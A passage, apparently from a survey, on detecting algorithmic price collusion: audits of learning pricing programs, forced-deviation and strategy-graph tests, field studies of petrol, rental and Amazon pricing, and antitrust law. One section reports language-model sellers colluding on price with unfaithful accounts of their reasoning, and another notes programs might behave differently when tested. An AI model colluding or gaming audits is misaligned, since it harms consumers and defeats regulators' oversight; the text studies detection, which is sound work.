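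The formula is a worst-case bound, so the estimates may be accurate much sooner. But the test adds a margin of error, based on the same formula, to the estimated regret, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about a quarter as many periods to pass.

The simulated Q-learning sellers chose a random price in only 1 per cent of periods. For them, the margin at 95 per cent confidence would be about 150 after a million periods, although their profit per period could never exceed 1. The simulation leaves out this margin and compares estimated regret directly with the threshold. With the margin added, every seller would fail, including perfectly competitive ones. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is large. They think the audit best suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they list reducing its data needs as an open problem.

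### Poor optimisation or collusion

A seller can also fail the audit because it is bad at setting prices. Suppose both firms in the duopoly have a cost of 0.2. One charges 1.10 by mistake, and the other charges 0.875, the price that maximizes its own profit in response. The first firm earns 0.304, less than the 0.36 it would earn if both competed, and its regret is 0.079. If the two firms instead colluded at 1.10, each would have a regret of only 0.051. Higher regret is therefore not a sign of more collusion.

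Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that such a seller would fail. They reply that firms use pricing algorithms to make money and that good algorithms are readily available, so a firm has no reasonable business purpose for using one that does not optimise. Hartline adds that no one can tell from prices alone whether a seller is strategically committing to a high price or does not know better. He therefore prefers to define competitive behaviour and require it, without deciding which departures are collusive.

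This is a reasonable defence of a rule that all sellers must follow, but it does not make a failed audit evidence of collusion. In Baek and colleagues' model, firms that leave their rivals' prices out when fitting demand curves can end up charging the monopoly price through an ordinary statistical mistake. A competing firm can also fail the audit because of menu costs, which the audit ignores.

A patient firm may also fail the audit because it has correctly learned that undercutting would start a price war. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* describes this failure as intended, and describes algorithms that account for rivals' reactions as problematic for pricing. The audit thus gives the same result for a firm that has learned to collude and for one that has learned badly.

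An investigator can separate some of these cases by looking at both firms. In a cartel, both firms have regret and earn more than they would in competition. If one firm makes a mistake, only that firm has regret, and it earns less. Two firms that make the same mistake still look like a cartel. The random prices that the audit requires could help, because each random price cut is a small experiment. With both firms' records in time order, an investigator could check whether a rival tends to lower its price after such a cut. The audit does not use this information, because it compares profits only within each period.

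## Testing a pricing policy by querying it

In the two-firm, fifteen-price market of Calvano and colleagues, each firm's program has a rule that gives its next price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. If both firms charge 1.78 all year, their price record reveals only one of those 225 entries for each program. An authority that can query the programs can find the other 224. For example, it can enter the situation in which firm 1 charged 1.62 and firm 2 charged 1.78, read both programs' next prices, enter those, and repeat, to see how the programs would respond to a price cut that neither firm made.

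Checking which data a program uses is a poor substitute for querying it, because a program that ignores its rivals' prices can still be harmful. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that programs can learn to reward and punish without reference to the rival's actions, a mechanism he calls self-punishment.

### Forcing one price cut

In the test described earlier, Calvano and colleagues force one of two settled programs to charge its short-run best reply for a single period, then let both follow their learned rules again. They check whether the rival cuts its price in response, whether both prices return to their old level, and whether the cut lowers the long-run profit of the firm that made it. In their sessions, prices mostly recovered after five to seven periods, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

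After a price cut, the programs might return to their earlier prices simply because they form a stable system. One argument against this is that after a small cut, both programs lower their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense as punishment. But this argument assumes that a stable system would return smoothly. A learned rule can set very different prices in similar situations, so the programs may pass through low prices on the way back for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

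*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example showing that the same pattern can come from rules that do not protect the high price. Each firm can charge only the Nash price or the higher monopoly price. Both firms charge the low price after a period in which only firm 1 charged it, and the high price otherwise. If the researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, it earns 0.368 instead of 0.338 for one period, both firms earn 0.223 in the next, and then both return to the high price, so the test detects punishment. But firm 2 could charge the low price and earn 0.368 in every period, because firm 1 never responds to firm 2's cuts.

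Forcing firm 2 to cut its price as well would expose that example, but testing both firms is still not enough if each cut lasts only one period. In the no-cost market from the opening section, suppose both firms charge 6 and earn 36. If firm 1 cuts to 4.50, firm 2's rule is to respond by charging 4. Firm 2 then returns to 6 if firm 1 has returned to 6, but settles at 5.50 if firm 1 has stayed at 4.50.

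| Period | Firm 1's profit if it cuts once and returns to 6 | Firm 1's profit if it stays at 4.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.50 | 40.50 |
| 2 | 24.00 | 31.50 |
| 3 and later | 36.00 | 38.25 |

A patient firm loses from a one-time price cut but gains from a permanent one, so Den Boer and colleagues call for tests of permanent cuts as well as price increases.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reported such tests on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs. They trained each pair for two million periods in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched off learning and experimentation.

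The original pattern appeared. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from about 1.78. In 1,006 pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier levels or to the same cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

The researchers next forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which would have helped its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already found that price rises set off price wars in this market. It also found that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from those outcomes. The programs therefore react this way even when no high price is under threat.

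To find out why prices came back after a disturbance, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced play from every possible starting point. With learning off, last period's two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 pairs of prices, so play must eventually settle into an attractor, which is either one constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. Of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, 914 had only one attractor, so their prices would return to it after any disturbance. The small number of states does not by itself explain this, since pairs of random tables had 3.4 attractors on average. The random pairs returned to their old prices in only 70 per cent of trials and took 14 steps, whereas the trained pairs returned in 99 per cent and took five.

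The most important test looks for the best possible deviation, however long it lasts. If the rival's frozen rule sets the price r(s) after the price pair s, the most a firm can earn from s onwards is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δV(p, r(s))],

where π is the current profit and (p, r(s)) becomes the next state. With 225 states and 15 prices, a computer can solve this exactly. A one-period cut gained 0.035 at first and cost 0.208 later on average, so it seldom paid. The best plan produced the average gain of 17.5 per cent mentioned earlier, and in only one pair were both programs already doing the best they could against each other.

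Part of that gain may come from the training schedule, which differed from the original. When the researchers trained five more pairs until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but a one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan was still profitable on average.

They attribute the missed profit to too little experimentation, as in the lock-in described earlier. The table entries for situations where prices differ from the settled ones are based on a few early trials or none, so the algorithm doesn't discover a profitable plan that passes through those situations.

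### Re-matching programs that never met

A program that has learned a general strategy for collusion should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by forming 2,000 new pairs from programs trained in different runs, with learning turned off. Their collusion index, calculated from prices rather than profits, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell about as far, to 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Such programs would keep charging that price if they started there, but from most other states they have no shared way to return to it.

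An authority needs the programs of all the firms in the market and has to test them together, because a program that charges high prices with its own partners can look nearly competitive against standard opponents. When the researchers ran the programs against nine scripted opponents, the average index was 0.155. One of these opponents charged a high price until the program undercut it, and a low price from then on. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within four periods.

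Re-matching also weakens the idea that firms could accidentally collude by each buying software trained elsewhere. To collude through Q-learning, the published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues, competitors have to commit to the same algorithm, starting at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of prices. It takes this much synchronisation as a sign of an explicit cartel agreement.

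### How much of the punishment account survives

Some of these findings are weaker evidence than others against the view that the programs punish price cuts. A rule of charging 6 if both firms charged 6 last time, and 4 otherwise, also responds to a price rise with a price cut, and it can sustain collusion between patient firms. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, though it is unlike the collusion seen among human firms.

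A single attractor does not rule out punishment either. Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied every equilibrium of a three-price version of the market and found that in all 25 fully collusive ones, play returns to the monopoly price from every state. Calvano and colleagues reported the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign of robust cooperation. The return of prices after a shock is therefore weak evidence for either side. Failure with new partners is also ambiguous, because two firms that punish in different ways could fail to coordinate too.

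The profitable deviation is harder to dismiss. It shows that we cannot conclude the high price is an equilibrium just because a one-period cut is unprofitable. It does not contradict the high prices, or the finding that the rival's reaction makes a brief cut unprofitable. A firm would also need to know its rival's complete rule to calculate the best plan, so a manager who knew only that past price cuts had gone badly might reasonably leave prices unchanged.

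Defenders of the original account rely on the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that programs which experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. In a later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and examine how the rate and manner of experimentation determine whether genuine or spurious collusion emerges.

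Simulations by their critics partly support them. When den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning programs choose between only two prices, 41 per cent of runs ended with both firms using a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A firm using this rule charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. At the discount factor used, this is an equilibrium in which undercutting is punished. But about 53 per cent of runs did not end in an equilibrium. Across all runs, both firms charged the high price about three-quarters of the time, which means that many of the high prices were not part of such an equilibrium.

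Other algorithms may learn punishment more reliably than Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports punishment in every run that reached equilibrium play, with less variation between runs. Selecting those runs makes the result less surprising, because if a price cut raises profit at first but not overall, the rival must have responded in some way. The forced deviation was again a short-run best reply, so the better plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for Q-learning could exist here too.

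### Reading the shape of a strategy graph

An authority without cost and demand data cannot calculate whether a deviation is profitable, so in August 2026 Eschenbaum and Meylahn asked whether the pattern of responses is enough to identify collusion. They draw a strategy graph in which each node is a market state (last period's prices) and has one arrow to the state that the frozen policies produce next. Following the arrows from any state eventually leads to an attractor, which is a state or cycle of states that repeats. The graph may have several separate parts, each with its own attractor, and they take their measurements on the largest one.

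With three prices (low, middle and high) and two firms, the graph has nine nodes. In a competitive equilibrium, both firms charge the low price whatever happened before, so all nine arrows point to low–low. In a collusive equilibrium, high–high leads to itself. The other seven states lead to low–low, which is the punishment, and low–low leads back to high–high.

The main measure, maximum betweenness, detects this detour. It is the largest number of states whose paths to the attractor pass through any one state outside it, counting that state itself. The maximum is 1 in the competitive graph, where no state outside the attractor lies on another's path, and 8 in the collusive graph, where the paths from all eight states outside the attractor pass through low–low. A second measure, attractor in-degree, is the number of arrows that point directly at the attractor, and a third is the average number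 of steps to reach it.

The third graph in the table shows permanent punishment: high–high leads to itself, and every other state leads to low–low, where play stays.

| Measure on the largest part of the graph | Competitive | Collusive, with return to the high price | Collusive, with permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

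Permanent punishment looks competitive because the measurements leave out the high–high state, which forms a separate part of the graph on its own. Of the 28 equilibria the method classes as competitive, 27 are of this kind. Eschenbaum and Meylahn reply that learned policies rarely take this form. But Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning can produce it under certain conditions, and a firm that knew about the audit could program it deliberately. An authority could guard against this by starting from the prices charged in the market and checking which part of the graph they belong to. Chica and colleagues also describe firms that fall back to the Nash price after a deviation and then raise prices step by step. The graph measures should detect this pattern easily, since every deviation leads through the same sequence of low and rising prices.

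To test the measures on learned policies, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices. They varied the weight on future profit from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive pairs. The profit-based collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with attractor in-degree and 0.57 with average path length. Among pairs with a weight of 0.95, the correlation for betweenness was 0.73, so differences in the weight do not fully explain the result. In the most collusive of these pairs, typically 223 of 224 states led through a single state on the way back to the attractor.

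The first two measures also worked for a different learning algorithm and for a sample in which half the pairs were re-matched programs. In that sample, average path length was nearly uninformative, with a correlation of 0.18.

A correlation of 0.67 means that betweenness accounts for less than half of the variation in the index, too little to decide an individual case. The researchers propose no cut-off and describe the method as a screen that can direct an authority to states worth examining. They note that a bottleneck may reflect an operational constraint, or an arbitrary answer in a state that rarely came up in training.

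The earlier dispute also applies to this method. In an equilibrium of the three-price game, every detour through low prices deters deviation, because otherwise the strategies would not be an equilibrium. Learned policies may not be equilibria, so their detours may not deter deviation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn compare the graphs with profits, not with the gain from the best deviation, so a high score means that prices are probably high, but it does not show that punishment keeps them high.

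*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) treats a central low-price node as a sign of punishment. It also proposes an automatic test that records how trained and untrained programs react to price cuts, measures how similar the price paths are, and checks whether the trained programs' reactions form a separate group. If they do, training has shaped the reactions, but those reactions may still not make deviation unprofitable. The trained pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also differed clearly from random ones, yet their reactions left profitable deviations open.

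Their experiments show that an authority must also know when each program changes its price and what it can see of its rival's prices. If the firms update at different times, the same state can lead to two different next states, depending on which firm moves first. When the programs never updated at the same time, those that saw their rival's current price still colluded, while those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update hardly did.

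### Written reasoning as evidence

Sellers that use language models can provide another kind of record, the reasoning the model writes before it sets a price. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (September 2026), Lee and Park tested whether this text reveals collusion. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and two Claude models from 2025, play 300-round pricing games against copies of themselves. They then compared what each model wrote with which variables actually moved together with its prices and whether it priced above or below its rival.

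Across the nine models, how accurately a model described what drove its prices had no significant relationship with how much it colluded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, with an average profit index of 0.98 in two-firm markets. Its cooperative intentions were explicit in its outputs and matched its prices, but its description of what drove those prices was among the less accurate. GPT-5's description was the most accurate, and its index was still 0.56. Mistral 7B had an index of 0.18 without using any cooperative language.

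Reading the text would therefore have caught one of these sellers easily and missed another. The classification was crude, since it relied on key words and counted any price above the rival's last one as cooperative. Reading the text would also have raised false alarms about Tran and Yu's agents, since most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. Lee and Park conclude that reasoning records cannot be the only safeguard. They suggest also presenting the model with hypothetical moves by its rival, as in the forced price cut test, but warn that a model might change its reasoning if it detects the test.

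### Frozen copies, large state spaces and access

All these tests examine a copy of the pricing rule that has stopped learning, but a program in use may keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs with learning switched on, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A test of frozen copies just after the re-matching would have found nearly competitive prices and missed their return to high levels. The error can also go the other way, because the 17.5 per cent gain assumes a rival that never changes its rule, and a rival that kept learning might stop its losses.

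An authority could instead request the learning rule together with the policy and let copies of all the programs compete in a simulated market. Luo and colleagues evaluate pricing strategies in roughly this way, treating each one as a trained policy plus a rule for adapting it. The authority would again need cost and demand data, because the programs learn from their simulated profits, which depend on both.

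The number of queries depends on the test. Following two programs for ten periods after a forced price cut takes 20 queries, however many states there are. Building the full strategy graph requires querying every state. An exact search for the best deviation does too, except for states that play can never reach. Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest sampling the states or grouping similar ones, but this may miss the responses that reveal a bottleneck. They add that programs are unlikely to learn over large state spaces and probably use a condensed description of the market. If so, the authority could query the programs using that description, provided the firm discloses it.

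The authority also has to repeat each query many times if a program chooses prices with some randomness, as language models usually do. The graph then shows probabilities instead of single arrows. Other programs may give different prices for the same query because they respond to stock levels or website traffic, which the authority may not know to include.

Finally, the authority has to check that the program it received is the one the firm uses. It can enter situations from the firm's records and compare the program's prices with those the firm charged. A mismatch would show that the copy is wrong, a manager overrides the program's prices, or some input is missing. A match confirms the copy only for situations that occurred, so a firm could still hand over a program with altered responses to price cuts that nobody has made. Detecting that would require access to the system that sets the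 live prices.

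## Evidence from real markets and its use in investigations

Researchers studying real markets seldom have access to the live pricing system and often do not know which sellers use pricing software. Studies of German petrol stations, American flats and Amazon sellers have still estimated how such software affects prices.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where the law makes every station's prices public. Pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations bought it. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from the prices, using a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article with the same title. They measured how often each station changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and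 how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break in the station's behaviour. If at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

About a fifth of stations qualified. That share is weak evidence by itself, because about 27 per cent would qualify by chance if every station had four break weeks scattered at random over three years. The timing is better evidence, since most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

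A station might adopt software because its market is changing, so a simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that the brand's headquarters supported the software. Headquarters' decisions affect whether a station adopts but should not depend on conditions at that station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) by about 15 per cent. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors had estimated an increase of 9 per cent.

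The estimate still depends on classifying stations correctly. If the procedure missed a tenth of the adopters and wrongly included a tenth of the other stations, it would understate how much adoption differs between brands, and a true increase of 12 per cent would look like 15 per cent. A brand may also have changed other things, such as its general pricing policy, when it introduced the software.

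Comparing markets gives better evidence about competition. Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted it, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. Forecasting demand better, or charging more when customers are less sensitive to price, should help a local monopolist too, so neither explains the results well.

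Competition can weaken without sellers punishing each other's price cuts, however. Once all the stations in a market had adopted, they were more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Adoption is defined partly by quick reactions to rivals, which explains part of this result but not the difference between cuts and rises. Immediate matching can deter price cuts, but a competing station would also match a cut to keep its customers. Lock-in and demand estimates that omit rivals could also cause margins to rise only where several sellers use learning software.

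The stations may also have used the same program. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose software many German stations adopted. If a single program sets prices for competing stations, it could coordinate those prices without any program learning to collude with another. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out which program each station uses.

### The sign of a correlation can depend on the detection method

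Petrol prices in many countries follow Edgeworth cycles, the pattern of gradual undercutting and sudden increases described earlier. Some studies associate the cycles with higher margins and others with lower ones. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, 2021) shows that part of this disagreement could come from how researchers detect the cycles.

They divided daily margins in Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany into 90-day records, one for each station and quarter. Research assistants then judged by eye whether each record showed a cycle, and a record counted as cycling only if everyone who examined it agreed. Margins were 2.39 Australian cents higher in cycling records than in other records in Western Australia and 1.27 cents higher in New South Wales, but 0.47 euro cents lower in Germany.

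The researchers then tried ten automatic methods on the same records. The table shows some of the results for the 35,685 German records.

| How cycles were detected | Agreement with the assistants | Margin in cycling records minus margin in others (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | – | −0.47 |
| Average increase larger than average decrease | 61% | +1.14 |
| Many big price increases | 65% | +0.35 |
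| Frequent swings around the average | 71% | −0.46 |
| Neural network combining several methods | 80% | −0.50 |

The first two automatic methods in the table come from earlier research. Of the four established methods that Holt and colleagues tested, one found no cycles in Germany, and the other three gave statistically significant results with the opposite sign to the assistants' labels. A method that never reported a cycle would have agreed with the assistants 60 per cent of the time, so 65 per cent is a poor score.

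The established methods mostly pick out records with large price movements. Margins that move a lot also tend to be high on average, because stations seldom sell below the wholesale price. In Germany, many of the most volatile records had no regular cycle, so these methods labelled records with high margins as cycles. The best method outperformed the others with only a few hundred hand-labelled records, which would cost a few hundred dollars to label.

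The comparison does not adjust for differences between stations, so neither sign shows that cycles cause high or low margins. Holt and colleagues also do not treat cycles as evidence of collusion, because forward-looking competitors could produce them. But a regulator who used a poor cycle detector could start with the wrong stations and then mistake their margins for confirmation.

### Rental software in the United States

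American landlords use software that recommends rents. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected landlords' adoption decisions by hand from industry surveys, press releases and social media, so they did not have to infer adoption from prices. They combined these records with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Two programs dominated the market: YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used one of them.

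The software made rents more responsive to demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats. Higher rents in good years are therefore not enough to show coordination.

The researchers next compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. More responsive pricing cannot explain this pattern by itself, because as adoption spreads it would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Strong local demand does not explain it either, because it should raise occupancy. Higher local costs could, because they raise rents and leave more flats empty.

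To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities and ran a conduct test. The demand estimates imply one markup if each owner maximises its own profit and a higher one if all users of a program maximise joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives two estimates of cost. For a flat with the average rent of $1,431 and the median price sensitivity in the study, own-profit pricing implies a markup of roughly $439 and a cost of $992. Joint pricing adds about $25 to the average markup, so the implied cost would be $967. They did not observe the true cost, so they tested which set of implied costs was less related to the characteristics of competing buildings, which should affect markups but not costs.

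For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint pricing among LRO users and among YieldStar users, with statistics of 2.67 and 2.93 respectively, where values above 1.96 are significant. It found no significant evidence of joint pricing between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, the statistic for all RealPage customers was 1.48, which is inconclusive. RealPage says it kept the two systems separate after the purchase, which would explain the weaker result.

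The extra $25 a month is less than 2 per cent of the average rent, but about 4.2 million flats used the software. The paper gives a total of $1.5 billion a year, although its monthly figure of $105 million implies about $1.26 billion. In a February 2026 presentation to the Federal Trade Commission, Calder-Wang and Kim gave a figure of $53, which assumes that all customers of the merged company price jointly. They also told the commission that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion".

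This caution is justified because the test compares two models and could favour one even if both are wrong. For example, if areas with many similar buildings also have unusual repair costs, the test could misclassify those costs as markups. Joint pricing could also result from a demand model that ignores competitors, experiments the program runs in many buildings at once, or an instruction in the code. Without access to the code, the researchers could not tell which.

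Another possible explanation is that the software pools information. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, note that sharing data can change prices even when every landlord competes, and they are developing a model to separate this effect from collusion. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, conclude that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition. They also show that landlords gain less from collusion when their buildings are nearly full, because a building with no empty flats cannot take tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the two hardly compete. An article on PYMNTS uses this argument to explain why the $25 is so small. If the argument is right, the rents expected under competition and under coordination are close together, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

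Later estimates do not always independently confirm this research. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) calculates how much coordination costs renters, but it assumes that observed rents reflect coordination, citing an earlier version of the same research.

### Repricing on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers use simpler programs that follow rules the seller selects. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, describes Leon Musolff's study of these programs, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*. The study uses data from one repricing-software supplier, covering 102,849 products and 55,121 sellers. A typical program lets a seller match the lowest competing price, always match Amazon's own price, or raise the price to a preset maximum when there is no competition. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Musolff's study as evidence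 that repricing software can raise prices, and Holt and colleagues cite it for the spread of price cycles to online retail.

An investigator who obtains the settings of such a program can see directly how the seller responds to rivals, but cannot tell from the settings alone whether the response is competitive matching or deterrence. That would require knowing whether the rule would still be profitable if rivals did not react to it.

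Prices can also rise without any punishment. Chen describes a study by Brown and MacKay of online shops that sell over-the-counter medicines. Some shops updated their prices much more often than others. A slow shop gains little from a price cut if a fast one will undercut it within the hour, so it keeps its price high and the fast one charges only slightly less. Simple pricing rules can also go badly wrong. In 2011, two booksellers' programs drove the price of a textbook on Amazon past $23 million.

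The evidence from other online markets is mixed. Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting found little or no evidence of collusive pricing on the Dutch site Bol.com. Where a product had only one seller, algorithmic prices were lower than prices set by people.

### What a statistical alarm can justify

These studies took years, but a competition authority that wants to monitor many markets needs a quick statistical test, or screen. Suppose it screens 1,000 markets, of which 2 per cent are collusive, using a test that detects 80 per cent of collusive markets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

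| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive markets | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other markets | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are correct; most were also false in the earlier example of a test trained on simulated markets. An alarm raises the probability of collusion from 2 to about 25 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate further but far from enough to impose a fine. If the authority screened only markets with credible complaints, and 20 per cent of those were collusive, 80 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct.

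A second positive result from a test with the same error rates would raise the probability of collusion from 25 to 84 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two tests of the same prices would often be wrong for the same reason, such as an unrecorded cost increase that looks like collusion. Cost records, internal messages or queries to the pricing program would therefore add more evidence than another price statistic.

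In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) describe how a statistical finding can start a legal case. American plaintiffs have used suspicious prices to persuade courts to hear their cases, which gave them access to the defendants' private documents, where they could look for evidence of an agreement. A case against dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange in the 1990s built on academic research by Christie and Schultz, who had noticed that dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

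### The need for an agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so it is lawful, and in 2015 a federal appeals court said that it "probably shouldn't be" illegal. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that plaintiffs also need "plus factors", facts suggesting that the firms did not decide independently. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a conduct test could serve as one.

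Competitors can form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent film distributors a letter that demanded restrictions on rival cinemas and named all the distributors as recipients. The Supreme Court held that it was enough for each distributor to know the plan called for joint action and take part. A software supplier's invitation to competing firms to join a common pricing scheme could play the same role as the letter.

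Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must also show in their complaint that an agreement is plausible before they can use discovery to obtain the other side's documents. The court wanted to spare firms the cost of weak lawsuits, but the messages and source code that could prove an agreement are often available only through discovery. Chassang and Ortner argue that reliable statistical screens could filter out weak cases and give strong ones a basis to proceed.

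In cases about shared software, courts have looked mainly at whether competitors exchanged private information. The table follows Chen's account.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' suits against RealPage (2023) | Continued in part | Each landlord allegedly supplied private data knowing that its competitors did too |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024), on rents | Continued | Landlords allegedly agreed to entrust sensitive data to Yardi and use its rents |
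| *MultiPlan* (2025), on payments to doctors | Continued in part | Alleged exchanges of information between the company and insurers, apart from the algorithm |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2024, upheld in 2025), on hotel prices | Dismissed | No alleged sharing of private data |
| *Mach v. Yardi* (California, 2025), on rents | Yardi won before trial | The disclosed source code did not prove that landlords shared confidential data |

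At the dismissal stage, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the cases that continued do not establish that anyone colluded. In *Mach*, the plaintiffs did get the source code, and it helped the defendant. The judge wrote that adopting a common software application is not itself an antitrust violation.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would not decide whether RealPage broke the law. The settlement would require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends rents, remove features that limit price decreases, and avoid discussions based on private data at user meetings.

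### New state laws

Several states have changed the rules by statute. New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, treats landlords' use of certain rent-recommendation services as an unlawful agreement, even if the services use only public data. Connecticut's law applies to rental services that use competitors' private data. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in any industry. It prohibits using shared pricing software as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

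By spring 2026, RealPage had challenged New York's law and a similar one in Berkeley, California, as violations of free speech. Colorado's governor had vetoed a bill on rental software. The US Congress had not passed a Senate bill that would presume an agreement when competitors use pricing software that relies on their private data.

### European Union and British law

EU law also requires coordination. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In a 2017 submission to the OECD, the EU said that each producer may still take account of what its competitors do or are likely to do. Parallel prices can support a case, but in its 1993 *Woodpulp* judgment the Court of Justice held that they prove coordination only if nothing else can plausibly explain them. Statistical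 evidence alone would rarely meet that standard, because costs, shared information and learning errors are often plausible explanations.

In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the system. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it. Two programs that independently learn to charge high prices would leave no such message as evidence.

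The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition on agreements and concerted practices. British authorities can also act against tacit collusion under the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets them investigate a whole market and order changes if its features harm competition. In 2014, after such an investigation, the Competition Commission concluded that the largest cement producers were coordinating and ordered one of them to sell a plant. This procedure suits algorithmic pricing better than a cartel case does, because the authority does not have to prove an agreement or concerted practice.

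### Access to data and code

Authorities can demand more than posted prices once they open an investigation. The US Justice Department can issue civil investigative demands for documents and answers before it sues. Article 18 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission require firms to provide all necessary information, and section 26 of the UK's Competition Act gives the British authority a similar power. These provisions are broad enough to cover costs, price logs and the settings of a pricing program.

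Some newer laws mention algorithms or tests directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission demand access to firms' data and algorithms, and explanations of them, but only to enforce that act, which regulates the largest platforms. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition authority require a firm to run a specified test as part of the authority's work on powerful digital firms. This power comes closest to the queries and forced price cuts described earlier, but most sellers that use pricing software are outside both regimes.

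Chen notes that inspecting source code works well for simple rules but reveals little about a large learned model. Chassang and Ortner recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. A pricing program could also behave differently under test, which is another reason to compare its answers with live prices.

### Whether to widen liability

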